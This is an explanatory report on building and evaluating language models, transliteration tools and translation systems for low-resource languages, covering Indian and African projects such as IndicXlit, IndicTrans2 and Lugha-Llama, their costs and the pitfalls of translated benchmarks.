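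The 70-billion-parameter version of Sahabat-AI came out in June 2025 and handles Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese and Balinese, as Fortune (2025) reported. It runs on two H100s, according to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, and two H100s have 160. GoTo uses the model in its food delivery search and says that more searches now end in an order. This is weak evidence of the model's general ability in Indonesian, but it measures something users care about.

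In October 2026, GoTo released a model with 27 billion parameters for Indonesian and four regional languages. The Jakarta Post's *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026) calls the model open source, but the newspaper ran the article as advertising. Without independent tests, it is hard to tell whether it is better than the model with 70 billion parameters. If it is nearly as good, it would offer similar quality at a much lower running cost.

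Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues did the same for African languages in *Lugha-Llama* (2025). They continued pretraining Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 10 billion tokens. Scores on AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in African languages, rose by up to eight percentage points over the original, with some of the largest gains in Igbo, according to the project page. At release, Lugha-Llama had the best overall score of any open-weight model on IrokoBench, the collection that includes AfriMMLU.

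OpenEuroLLM exists to build models from scratch, but it also adapts other developers' models. Its *Qwen3.5-9B-EU-SFT* is a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that OpenEuroLLM fine-tuned on instructions in European languages. The consortium describes it as a first pass, and it let OpenEuroLLM work on instruction tuning before Prelude was ready.

### How translated tests mislead

Most of the scores in the last few paragraphs come from tests written in English and then translated. Translating a test is cheaper than writing thousands of new questions, and it lets researchers compare a model's Swahili with its English on the same questions. But the scores can be too low or too high, for several reasons.

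Bad translation usually lowers test scores. Suppose a model would answer 80% of a four-choice test correctly in any language, but translation software garbles 15% of the questions so badly that the model can only guess. Its score falls to 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 25 = 71.8%, and readers conclude that it is eight points worse in that language than in English. Garbled questions also narrow the gap between good and bad models. A weaker model with a true score of 60% gets 54.8%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 20 points to 17.

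The subject matter of a translated benchmark can inflate a model's score. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) found in *Global MMLU* that 28% of the questions in a sample from MMLU require culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that require geographical knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. A model that learned American history from English text can do well on a Yoruba translation of these questions without knowing anything about Yoruba history, so its score would overstate how well it answers someone in Ibadan who asks about a local festival.

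Training on translated text can add to this. Airavata's developers used the same software to translate its training instructions and some of its tests, so the model had practiced on the software's Hindi, which may differ from the Hindi people write. An experiment by Buzaaba and colleagues raises the same question. They had GPT-4o translate 200 million tokens of educational English pages into Swahili, then continued pretraining on the result. The translations improved test scores more than the English originals or existing collections of Swahili text did.

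The conclusion that good Swahili text is scarce is surely true. But IrokoBench consists of human translations of English questions, many from exams, and translated educational pages resemble these more than Swahili news does. Part of the gain from the translated pages may therefore come from this resemblance. A test that Swahili speakers wrote themselves could show how much.

Some translated tests are too hard to measure progress. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters on AfriMGSM, IrokoBench's school mathematics problems, in ten African languages. The average score was 2.2% before continued pretraining and 2.1% after. Out of 250 problems per language, the number of right answers rose from five to eight in Kinyarwanda and fell from seven to three in Yoruba, but these changes are mostly luck. The model could have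 become much better at reading Yoruba without scoring higher, because a model this small can hardly do the arithmetic in any language.

OpenEuroLLM's choice of benchmarks for Prelude helps reduce the problem by combining translated tests with local exams. Belebele has passages and questions that people translated into more than a hundred languages, and Global MMLU is a translation of MMLU. INCLUDE collects questions from real exams in 44 languages, written by local teachers and examiners. A model that does well on the first two and badly on INCLUDE is probably better at the language than at local knowledge. However, INCLUDE's exams differ in difficulty, so a lower score in Greek than in Polish may only mean that the Greek exam was harder. Asking speakers directly, as Sainz and colleagues did in Basque, is a better way to evaluate a finished assistant.

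### Cost and results compared

Developers report computing in different ways, so the table gives rough estimates of A100-hours for models whose developers didn't report them. The estimates assume the same speed as BLOOM's training. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, BLOOM took 6 × 176 billion parameters × 366 billion tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 operations. It used 1.08 million A100-hours, which is about 3.6 × 10^17 operations per A100-hour.

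| Model | Route | A100-hours | Result in the target languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IndicBERT v2 | Encoder | 100 per pass over its text (estimate) | 2 points above a strong earlier encoder |
| Lugha-Llama 8B | Adaptation | 1,300 (estimate) | Up to 8 points above Llama 3.1 8B on AfriMMLU |
| SEA-LION 9B | Adaptation | 31,000 (estimate) | Better than Google's Gemma 2 9B |
| MORENA 1.5B | From scratch | 22,000 | Fewer bits per byte than 25 other models |
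| BLOOM 176B | From scratch | 1.08 million | Its 7.1B version lost to a bigram model in 20 of 46 languages |
| Prelude 9B | From scratch | 1.5 million (estimate) | Among the strongest open models its developers tested |
| Apertus 70B | From scratch | 18 million (estimate) | 3 points above Llama 3.1 70B on XCOPA |

The estimates could easily be off by a factor of two, since smaller models and newer software use processors differently. They also leave out failed runs, staff and data. At about $1.80 an hour, the price implied by Vambo's figures, adapting Lugha-Llama would have cost about $2,400 and training Prelude about $2.8 million.

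Adapting a model is cheap because someone else has already paid to train it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 1,500 times as many as Buzaaba and colleagues added. Training the version with 8 billion parameters would have taken some 2 million A100-hours. If Meta had not published the weights, Buzaaba and colleagues would have needed a budget like Prelude's to get a comparable starting point.

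MORENA is the main evidence that a model trained from scratch on a small budget can compete. It predicted text better than Lugha-Llama, with fewer bits per byte, in eight of its 12 African languages. Lugha-Llama has more than five times as many parameters and costs correspondingly more to run, so the extra money Vambo spent on training could pay off once enough people use MORENA. Vambo also reports that the instruction-tuned version of MORENA came first in the five languages it compared.

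This fits what Chang and colleagues found with Goldfish, whose small models predicted text well in languages where large ones struggled, but barely beat guessing on a reading test. Bits per byte reflects spelling, grammar and word choice more than reasoning, which depends more on the size of the model and on the English, mathematics and code that dominate Prelude's training. MORENA is worth trying for a keyboard or a spelling checker in Shona. For an assistant that answers farmers' questions, a larger adapted model is the safer first choice until someone tests both on questions that Shona speakers wrote.

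Encoders are the cheapest type of model and are often sufficient. A ministry that wants to route complaints to the right office, for example, does not need a model that generates text. If it has a few thousand labeled complaints, it can fine-tune IndicBERT in an afternoon and run it on its own computers. Encoders also cannot invent an answer, as a generative model can.

There are fewer options for Wolof. MORENA leaves it out, and BLOOM's training data includes only about six megabytes of it. A team in Dakar could start from Aura-2B, which was trained on some Wolof, or continue pretraining a larger open model and accept less efficient tokenization. Either model would need testing on Wolof questions written by Senegalese speakers.

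## Transliteration

Newspapers and schools in India write Hindi in Devanagari, and most of the Hindi text that developers collect is in that script. Many Hindi speakers type in Roman letters instead, because phones and computers have long supported them best. For example, they may write *aap kaise hain* ("how are you?") for आप कैसे हैं. Transliteration converts a word from one script to another and keeps its sound. Unlike translation, it doesn't change the language.

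*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examines WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers sent to an Indian health charity. More than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Roman letters. In Kannada and Marathi, native script was somewhat more common.

Romanized Hindi has no fixed spelling. People write काम ("work") as *kaam* or *kam*, and कम ("less") as *kam*. So *kam mila* can mean that someone got work or that they got less. A program that converts one word at a time can't determine which word is meant, but it can output both.

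### How AI4Bharat built Aksharantar

A model needs examples of words written in both scripts to learn transliteration. AI4Bharat's Aksharantar dataset has 26 million such word pairs in 21 languages, about 21 times as many pairs as earlier datasets (Madhani, Parthan and colleagues, 2022, *Aksharantar*).

| Source | Word pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Single-language text (IndicCorp) | 24.5 million |
| Earlier public datasets | 1.2 million |
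| Parallel corpora | 1.0 million |
| Annotators | 451,000 |
| Names in Wikidata, a public database | 229,000 |

The rows add up to more than 26 million because the sources overlap.

Single-language text is useful because Indian languages borrow many English words and write them in their own scripts, such as कंप्यूटर ("computer"). The team first trained rough models on the pairs it already had, one for each direction. It used one model to romanize the native words in IndicCorp, then looked for English words that shared at least three four-letter sequences with each romanized word. If the model turned कंप्यूटर into "computar", the search would find "computer", since both contain *comp*, *ompu* and *mput*. Both models then scored the pair, and the team kept it if the average score was high enough.

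Software guessed which words correspond in each pair of translated sentences in the parallel corpora. Most of these word pairs are translations, but names and borrowed words sound alike in both languages. A statistical method picked those out, and a rule-based check of the consonants caught leftover translations, such as उपयोग (*upyog*) paired with "usage". People then checked a sample of the mined pairs in 12 languages and accepted 89% on average. Most of the rejected pairs were only partly wrong.

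Mining finds mainly names and borrowed words, so the team also hired 68 native speakers to write romanizations of ordinary words. For each word, one annotator entered up to four spellings in a phone app, and a more experienced one checked them and could add two more. Annotators earned 2 rupees (2.6 US cents) per word. They supplied only 2% of the collection but most of the 16,000 pairs in Manipuri, a language of northeastern India.

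The test set contains 103,005 pairs in 19 languages, all from the annotators. Its four parts cover frequent words, words chosen for their varied letter sequences, Indian names and foreign names. The same Roman word can occur in several languages, so the team deleted any training pair whose Roman or native word appeared in any language's test set.

### How IndicXlit works

Madhani and colleagues used the pairs to train IndicXlit, an encoder–decoder with about 11 million parameters. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, but its tokens are single characters. The encoder reads a tag for the target language followed by the Roman letters, and the decoder writes the native word one character at a time, choosing from 780 characters that cover all the scripts. With the Hindi tag, the name *kamal* should come out as कमल, and with the Gujarati tag as કમલ.

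One model serves all 21 languages. Malayalam has about 400 times as many training pairs as Manipuri, so the team sampled the training data at a temperature of 1.5, which cut the ratio to about 54 to 1. In a separate test on 15 languages, sharing one model raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 51.5%. Nepali rose from 14.8% to 44.2%, while Hindi gained less than two points.

The decoder keeps the four most promising spellings as it writes, so it ends with a ranked list. A second step reorders the list using how common each word is in ordinary text:

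final score = 0.9 × transliteration score + 0.1 × word-frequency score

A user might type *namasthe*, a spelling common in southern India. Taken literally, the letters give नमस्थे, which isn't a word. Suppose, for illustration, that नमस्थे scores 0.45 for transliteration and 0 for frequency, while the correct नमस्ते scores 0.40 and 0.98. Their final scores are then 0.405 and 0.458, so नमस्ते ranks first. The documentation for AI4Bharat's software uses the same word and lists नमस्ते first, ahead of नमस्थे and three other misspellings.

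### Top-1 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of words for which the model's first choice exactly matches the reference. Researchers also report the character error rate, which is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the reference. Here is how both would work on four words:

| Typed | Reference | First choice | Exact match | Character error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
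| kaise | कैसे | कैसे | Yes | 0% |
| namasthe | नमस्ते | नमस्ते | Yes | 0% |
| kam | काम | कम | No | 1/3 = 33% |
| khurasan | खुरासान | खुरासन | No | 1/7 = 14% |

Top-1 accuracy is 2/4 = 50%, and the average character error rate is 12%. The last row is a real IndicXlit output, which Madhani and colleagues consider a valid alternative spelling of the place name. Top-1 accuracy understates how useful the model is because it counts this spelling as wrong and leaves out काम, which is second on the list, where a keyboard user could tap it.

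### Results by language and word type

The main earlier benchmark was Dakshina, a set of common Wikipedia words in 12 South Asian languages. Its creators' best system averaged 51.8%, and IndicXlit reached 60.6% without reordering. AI4Bharat calls this a 15% improvement, a relative figure; the gain is about nine percentage points. The gain was largest in languages related to Hindi, such as Marathi (49.7% to 64.9%), and small in Tamil (65.7% to 68.1%).

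| Test words | First choice correct | After reordering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dakshina, ten languages | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| Frequent words | 69.7% | 79.5% |
| Varied letter sequences | 59.1% | 65.7% |
| Indian names | 43.4% | 46.7% |
| Foreign names | 38.3% | 39.8% |

Names are the hardest words to transliterate, even though they make up much of the mined data. Reordering hardly helps with them, because most names are rare in ordinary text. Over all the test words, accuracy after reordering ranges from 80% in Telugu and Kannada to 26% in Kashmiri. Urdu, which like Kashmiri uses a script derived from Arabic, is at 47%. Of the errors the team examined by hand, 60% involved vowels, often a short one in place of a long one or the reverse. The model also gets acronyms wrong, because it transliterates them as if they were pronounced as words.

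Almost all of the gain from new data came from mined pairs. For nine larger languages, adding the pairs mined from IndicCorp raised accuracy on Dakshina from 54.2% to 62.9%, and adding the annotators' pairs changed nothing. Over all the test sets, Madhani and colleagues credit the annotators' pairs with 2.5 points. Most of that comes from a Gujarati score of 38.39%, which their results elsewhere list as the score for Konkani. Using the Gujarati score listed there, the gain is about half a point. Paying annotators therefore did little for the large languages' scores, but it made the test set possible and supplied most of the pairs in Manipuri and Kashmiri.

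### One script for related languages

Transliteration can also help other models. Most Indian scripts have matching letters, which is why IndicShift can merge them. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, lists those letters in nearly the same order for each script, so a program can turn Gujarati into Devanagari by subtracting 384 from each character's number. The Gujarati ઘર becomes घर, which is also the Hindi word for "house", so a model can use one token for both. Researchers call this script unification. According to *Exploiting Language Relatedness for Low Web-Resource Language Model Adaptation* (2021), languages related to Hindi share many more words with it after conversion than with English.

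*Samanantar* (2021) introduced AI4Bharat's translation model IndicTrans, which converts all its Indian text to Devanagari, then converts the output back. Its successor, IndicTrans2, does the same.

Without transliteration, a difference in script can block transfer almost completely. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* reports a test of topic classifiers on languages written in two scripts. In the languages other than Chinese, the classifiers labeled 61% to 76% of sentences correctly in the script they were trained on, but only 8% to 26% in the language's other script. Converting all the text to Latin script raised the lower range to 14% to 50%.

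Results for larger models are mixed. In *IndicBART* (2021), a pretrained model for generating Indian-language text, a single script generally gave better translations than separate scripts, with clear benefits for Kannada, Punjabi and Oriya. But in *Vārta* (2023), models that write headlines did best with the original scripts. IndicXlit scored 63.6% with a single output script and 63.1% with several. The team kept several because Arabic-based scripts don't map neatly onto Devanagari.

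The gain is probably greatest for languages with little text of their own. A shared script also makes some unrelated words look the same after conversion. In *Scripts Through Time*, a survey of these methods, Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre (2026) warn that this problem is especially serious in Chinese, where different characters often share a pronunciation.

### Romanized text as input to a language model

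Converting Indian languages to Roman letters has a different advantage, because English-centered models already have tokens for those letters. Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RomanSetu* by continuing to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 500 million words in each of five Indian languages and English. One version trained on the Indian text in native scripts, and the other on the same text romanized by IndicXlit.

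| Language | Tokens per word, native script | Tokens per word, romanized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 7.36 | 2.98 |
| Marathi | 8.91 | 3.64 |
| Tamil | 12.11 | 4.89 |
| Malayalam | 12.85 | 5.04 |
| Gujarati | 18.44 | 3.39 |

A Hindi document therefore needs about 60% fewer tokens when romanized, and a Gujarati one over 80% fewer. After both versions were trained on instructions, Husain and colleagues compared their translations from English using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference. The romanized version averaged 40.8 after conversion back to native script, and the native version 37.4. The gap was larger when both outputs were compared in Roman letters, 53.6 to 46.9, probably because converting back introduces errors. The paper also reports an eight-point advantage in native script, apparently because it misplaces the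 46.9.

On other tasks, the romanized version scored higher than the native version at choosing causes and effects (45 to 37), but lower at judging whether a text is positive or negative (82 to 89) and at answering translated yes-or-no questions (47% to 60%).

Romanization is best seen as a cheap workaround for a poor tokenizer. Joshi and colleagues added Hindi tokens to a newer model and got down to 1.25 tokens per Hindi word, less than half of what romanized Hindi needs in Llama 2. Their method also avoids having to convert text back from Roman letters. A team that can't afford to train new tokens may still prefer romanization.

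### Whether general models now do the job

In 2025, Azam, Sadique and colleagues compared general language models with IndicXlit in *Beyond Specialization*. Each model converted Roman words in ten languages to native script. The averages below give each language equal weight:

| Model | Average top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 980,000 word pairs | 57.3% |
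| GPT-4o | 54.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% |
| IndicXlit | 53.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 41.7% |
| Mistral Large | 35.0% |

The comparison is probably unfair to IndicXlit, because its scores match those Madhani and colleagues got without reordering. Reordering adds almost 11 points on Dakshina, more than GPT-4.5's lead. The test words had also been public for years, so the general models may have seen them in training. The general models' advantage looks more real on names, where reordering does little. They also did better on misspelled and oddly capitalized words. GPT-4.5 got 26% of these right and IndicXlit 17%, though the test had only 100 words per language.

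The best general models have improved a lot since then, and some developers now use them for transliteration. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) used the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to romanize native-script text for pretraining data in 12 Indian languages. The model also checked the result against the original and rewrote it where needed. Translating English into native script and then romanizing it worked better than translating straight into romanized text, which produced more invented content and leftover English.

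Models are still uneven at writing directly in Roman letters. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) had four models turn 142 English questions and answers into romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash slipped into native script in 24 of its Telugu answers, and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, returned the English unchanged in 19 of its Kannada ones. Native speakers rated a selection of answers out of 12, and the averages were 10.7 for GPT-5.5, 9.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.5 for Qwen3.5. Each language had only one rater, and the selection deliberately included failures. An automatic similarity score barely separated the top two models and gave untranslated English a perfect score.

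Models also understand romanized text less well. Khullar and colleagues had them sort the charity's messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages too vague to judge. On a 100-point scale that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, Qwen3 scored 78.2 on native-script messages and 70.5 on romanized ones. It scored 78.0 on the romanized ones after GPT-4o had converted them to native script. But when GPT-4o converted and judged every message in one step, it caught only 52% of the romanized emergencies, down from 64%. When it did this only for messages it had first called too vague, it caught 69%. A health service should therefore test conversion on its own emergencies before relying on it.

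IndicXlit's main advantage is that it is small. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 22 megabytes, so it can run on a phone without a connection, and users' messages don't have to leave the device. It isn't especially fast. Tomar, Abrol and Agarwal (2026) measured it in *NADIR* at about 77 words per second on one graphics processor. Their own model, which has 27 million parameters and writes all the characters of a word at once, reached 1,005 words per second, but its average character error rate was 15.8%, against 14.4% for IndicXlit.

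Either speed is fast enough for a keyboard. Romanizing 500 million words would take 75 days at 77 words per second, but a converter that ignores context only has to process each distinct word once. The Hindi part of IndicCorp has about 1.5 million distinct words that occur more than once, which would take a little over five hours. A general model that uses the whole sentence to choose between काम and कम has to process the full text, so its more accurate choices take much more computing time on a large corpus.

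### Small open components

IndicXlit doesn't fit the 2021 definition of a foundation model because Madhani and colleagues trained it on labeled word pairs for a single task, and its data are broad only in the number of languages. GPT-4.5 fits the definition, and transliteration is one of many things it can do without special training.

IndicXlit is best seen as a small open component that others build into larger systems. Its weights are under the permissive MIT license, the annotators' pairs are under CC BY, and Madhani and colleagues put no restrictions on the mined pairs. As with a foundation model, its tendencies carry over to systems that use it. For example, the romanized text that Husain and colleagues made for Llama 2 follows IndicXlit's spelling, which is probably more regular than real users' spelling.

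The Aksharantar dataset may remain in use longer than the IndicXlit model. Azam and colleagues used it to fine-tune GPT-4o, and Tomar and colleagues used it to train their faster competing model. According to the *indic transliterate* page on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, an outside developer also used the dataset to train a replacement for IndicXlit on current software instead of reusing IndicXlit's weights.

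## Machine translation

A translation system has to find words in another language with the same meaning, whereas transliteration changes only a word's script. The system usually learns to translate from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Large languages have many millions of these pairs. Dogri, a language of northern India, had no public pairs until AI4Bharat hired people to translate some.

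AI4Bharat's translator IndicTrans2 covers English and India's 22 scheduled languages. *IndicTrans2* (Gala, Chitale and colleagues, 2023) reports the measured effect of most steps in building it. The team published the models with their training corpus (BPCC) and a new test (IN22). Meta had already released its translator NLLB-200 with a new test, FLORES-200 (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022, *No Language Left Behind*).

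### BLEU and chrF

Developers measure progress by comparing a system's output with a human translation, called the reference. The oldest common score, BLEU, counts how many of the output's words, and sequences of up to four words, also occur in the reference. The words have to match exactly, which is a problem in languages where words take many forms. In Swahili, *nyumba* means "house" and *nyumbani* means "at home". A system that writes one in place of the other gets no credit for the word.

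chrF compares sequences of characters, called n-grams, where n is the length of the sequence. For each length, precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output. Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* gives the standard settings, which average both over lengths from 1 to 6 and combine the averages P and R with β = 2:

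chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Suppose that the reference is *nyumbani* and the system writes *nyumba*:

| Length n | n-grams in *nyumba* | n-grams in *nyumbani* | Shared | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 100% | 71% |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 33% |
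| Average | | | | 100% | 59% |

The score is 5 × 1 × 0.594 / (4 × 1 + 0.594) = 0.65, or 65 out of 100. If the reference were *nyumba* and the system wrote *nyumbani*, precision and recall would swap and the score would be 88. Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight, so omissions lower the score more than additions.

Gala and colleagues mainly used chrF++, which also counts matching words and pairs of words. Their results show why, since BLEU made the Tamil translations look far worse than human judges found them. For translation from English, IndicTrans2 got a BLEU score of 33.5 in Hindi and only 14.4 in Tamil, where words take many more endings. Its chrF++ scores were 56.7 and 49.5. Human judges gave the Hindi 4.56 out of 5 and the Tamil 3.90, a gap much closer to the one in chrF++, though scores in different languages are never strictly comparable.

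chrF still measures only resemblance. A translation that drops a "not" can score very well. Metrics that use a trained model, such as COMET, tend to agree better with human judges, but COMET relies on XLM-R, which covers only 13 of the 22 languages. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) describes a purpose-built replacement, which also stops at 13 languages because of limited money and resources.

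### Mining sentence pairs

Translators can't produce hundreds of millions of sentence pairs by hand. But the web contains a great deal of Hindi and English text, and some sentences in one language are translations of sentences in the other, even when nobody has linked them. Finding these pairs is called mining.

Gala and colleagues used LaBSE, a Google encoder that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, whatever their language. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

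similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If sentence vectors had two numbers instead of 768, an English sentence might have the vector (3, 4). A Hindi sentence at (4, 3) would have a similarity to it of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and one at (5, 0) would have 15 / 25 = 0.60. Gala and colleagues kept pairs above 0.80, so they would have kept the first pair and discarded the second.

The researchers had 2.1 billion sentences in Indian languages and 429 million in English. Comparing every possible pair would take about 9 × 10^17 calculations, so they grouped the vectors representing the English sentences into 100,000 clusters and searched only the 1,024 clusters nearest to each Indian-language sentence, using compressed vectors. They then recalculated the similarity of the best matches with the full vectors and kept those that met the threshold. About 6% of the Indian-language sentences had a match,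 which gave 121 million pairs. Another 4 million or so came from sites that publish the same material in several languages, such as government press releases and online courses.

The team also applied the threshold to pairs that others had mined. Ai2 had rebuilt Meta's training corpus by following the published method, and its Indian-language part contained 448 million pairs. Many of the sentences didn't match, and the filter removed about three quarters of the pairs. In Maithili it kept only 1.4%. To test whether filtering helped, the team trained two otherwise identical models for 11 languages, one on 384 million unfiltered pairs and one on the 94 million that passed. The model trained on filtered pairs was better in nearly every case. Assamese gained the most, 4.4 points for translation from English, although the filter had cut its data from 5.3 million pairs to about half a million.

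How well the method works depends on the quality of the vectors. LaBSE's similarity scores correlated with human ratings at an average of 0.47 over 11 languages, and at 0.11 in Odia. LaBSE also doesn't support several of the smaller languages, so the large-scale mining concentrated on 12 bigger ones.

Meta's researchers took a different approach to small languages. They trained a separate "student" encoder for each new language or family, teaching it to give each sentence the vector that an existing encoder would give its translation. They could then add a language without recalculating the vectors for billions of sentences in other languages. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* that this method produced 1.1 billion new sentence pairs for 148 languages. Together with back-translation, the new pairs raised chrF++ by 12.5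 points for translation into English from languages with fewer than 100,000 pairs.

### Human translations for the smallest languages

For languages with too little text to mine, AI4Bharat paid professional translators. They translated about 644,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, between 6,000 and 54,000 per language, and another 140,000 everyday sentences such as requests to a payment app. Including earlier collections, human translations make up about 2.2 million of the 230 million sentence pairs in BPCC, or 1%.

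The team first trained on all the data, then fine-tuned on the Wikipedia translations and a similar set that Meta had published. Fine-tuning added an average of 2.1 points for translation into Indian languages and 1.0 for translation into English. It lowered the score for Sindhi in Arabic script by about 3 points. The translators had written Sindhi in Devanagari, and software had converted it to Arabic script.

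A small set of good translations helps machine translation much more in some languages than in others. Dogri had 24,160 training pairs and Santali 25,128, compared with 39 million for Hindi. When IndicTrans2 translated the same test sentences into English, it scored 72.6 from Dogri and 45.3 from Santali. Dogri is related to Hindi and Punjabi and shares a script with Hindi in this corpus, so the model could apply what it had learned from them. Santali belongs to a different language family and has its own script.

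### Training, back-translation and distillation

IndicTrans2 consists of two encoder–decoders with about 1.1 billion parameters each, one for translating from English and one for translating into it. Each input begins with two tags that identify the source and target languages and their scripts, such as English in Latin script and Hindi in Devanagari. The tags let each model handle every language.

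AI4Bharat's first translator often garbled web addresses, emails and dates. In the training data for the new one, the team put markers around these items wherever they appeared in both sentences of a pair, so that the model would learn to copy them.

The team then used back-translation. A Hindi-to-English model needs to see a lot of good English output, and ordinary English text is plentiful. The team used its own model to translate 400 million English sentences into the Indian languages, then trained the model for the opposite direction to recover the original English. The machine-translated input contains mistakes, but the model learns to write real English. The team tagged these pairs so the model could distinguish them from the rest of the training data.

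Gala and colleagues back-translated 400 million sentences of Indian-language text, but this did not improve translation into Indian languages. They suspect that the extra text was too similar to what they already had, since both were largely news, and that it was too little once divided among so many languages. They got a small gain by instead reusing the English sentences and their machine translations in the forward direction.

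Distillation, the last step, trains a small "student" model to imitate a large one. The student learns to match the probabilities that the large model gives to each possible next token, which contain more information than the correct answer alone. AI4Bharat's student models have 211 million parameters and take up 2 gigabytes instead of 12. They scored less than a point lower on average than the large ones, though translation into English from Bodo and Kashmiri dropped by more than 2.5 points.

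The table shows the change in chrF++ at each step. The figures for machine-made pairs are averages over the 22 languages on the general part of IN22.

| Step | Data | Into Indian languages | Into English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering mined pairs | 384 million pairs cut to 94 million | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on human translations | Tens of thousands of pairs for most languages | +2.1 | +1.0 |
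| Adding machine-made pairs | About 400 million per direction | +1.7 | +3.0 |
| Distilling to 211 million parameters | 110 million pairs | −0.2 | −0.9 |

### Translating between Indian languages

Almost all these pairs have English on one side. A user can translate Tamil into Kashmiri by running both models in turn, with English in the middle. To do this with one model, the team joined the encoder of one to the decoder of the other and fine-tuned the result. It made most of the training data by translating 100,000 English sentences into all 22 languages and pairing the translations with each other, which gives 46 million pairs across 22 × 21 = 462 directions. The direct model scored about a point lower than the two-step route and needed half the computation.

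Malik, Nissar and Iqbal (2026), in *BharatSetu*, did the same on a larger scale. They used a model from Sarvam to translate 984,764 English sentences into the 22 languages, enough for about 455 million pairs between Indian languages. Nobody has checked the translations, and the paper reports no quality results. It proposes that speakers correct the translations over time. Correcting one Tamil sentence would improve its pairs with English and the 21 other languages.

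### How the systems compare

FLORES-200 allows comparisons in 40,602 translation directions. People translated its sentences from English texts in Wikimedia projects, a third each from news, travel guides and children's nonfiction. A language entered the test only if independent raters accepted at least 90% of its translations. On the older half of the test, NLLB-200 raised the average BLEU score over 10,000 directions from 16.7 to 24.0, the 44% improvement that Meta advertised.

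IN22 has 2,527 English sentences about Indian subjects or from everyday conversations, with translations in all 22 languages. To keep translators from copying machine translations, Gala and colleagues compared each batch with the output of several systems. If a batch was much closer to one system's output than to the others', they gave the work to another translator.

The averages below are for translation from English into the 12 languages in which human judges rated all four systems. The judges rated 100 sentences per language from 1 to 5 for how well they kept the meaning, without knowing which system produced them.

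| System | IN22, general part (chrF++) | FLORES-200 (chrF++) | Human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IndicTrans2 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 4.22 |
| Microsoft Azure, May 2023 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 4.07 |
| Google Translate, May 2023 | 50.7 | 54.3 | 3.90 |
| NLLB-200, 54.5 billion parameters | 49.3 | 51.4 | 4.02 |

IndicTrans2 came first in every column, though its lead over the commercial systems was small on FLORES-200. AI4Bharat had built IN22, and the judges came from the same pool of translators who had written its references, so they may have preferred similar wording. In tests covering more languages, the judges' preference for IndicTrans2 over Google and NLLB-200 was statistically significant, but its advantage over Azure was not. The judges also ranked NLLB-200 above Google, the reverse of the order by chrF++. In Assamese they rated NLLB-200 slightly higher than IndicTrans2, which had scored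 four points higher on chrF++.

The differences were largest in small languages. For translation into Dogri, IndicTrans2 scored 57.8 on IN22 and Google scored 47.8. For translation into Santali, IndicTrans2 scored 33.4 and the largest NLLB-200 model scored 25.5. None of the other three systems supported Bodo. The four systems' scores were much closer for translation into English.

### What the licenses changed

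Gala and colleagues give NLLB-200's ban on commercial use as one reason for releasing IndicTrans2 and its data under permissive terms. This difference in terms matters little to researchers. *CorIL* (2025), a project on translation between Indian languages, experimented with both models, for example.

The license matters much more for companies. A startup in Bengaluru can fine-tune IndicTrans2 on legal documents and sell the result without asking permission, but a company in Dakar can't do the same with NLLB-200. So the license matters most in countries where nobody has built a permissively licensed alternative.

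Meta's release still helped produce the Indian alternative, IndicTrans2. Gala and colleagues used Meta's language identifier, lists of offensive words, human-translated training sentences and the part of FLORES-200 meant for tuning models, as well as the mined corpus that Ai2 had rebuilt. They then added five more languages or scripts to the FLORES tuning set and published the additions. IndicTrans2 would have been more expensive to make if Meta had kept its data and tools to itself, as it kept the commercial rights.

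### Newer releases and general language models

Since 2023, developers have increasingly made translators by adapting general language models, as Google did when it built TranslateGemma from its open-weight Gemma 3. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using MetricX, an automatic estimate of translation errors in which lower is better. From English into Bengali, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 2.56, TranslateGemma of the same size scored 1.88, and TranslateGemma with 12 billion parameters scored 2.12. The smaller TranslateGemma also beat the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in Arabic, Czech and Latvian, among other languages.

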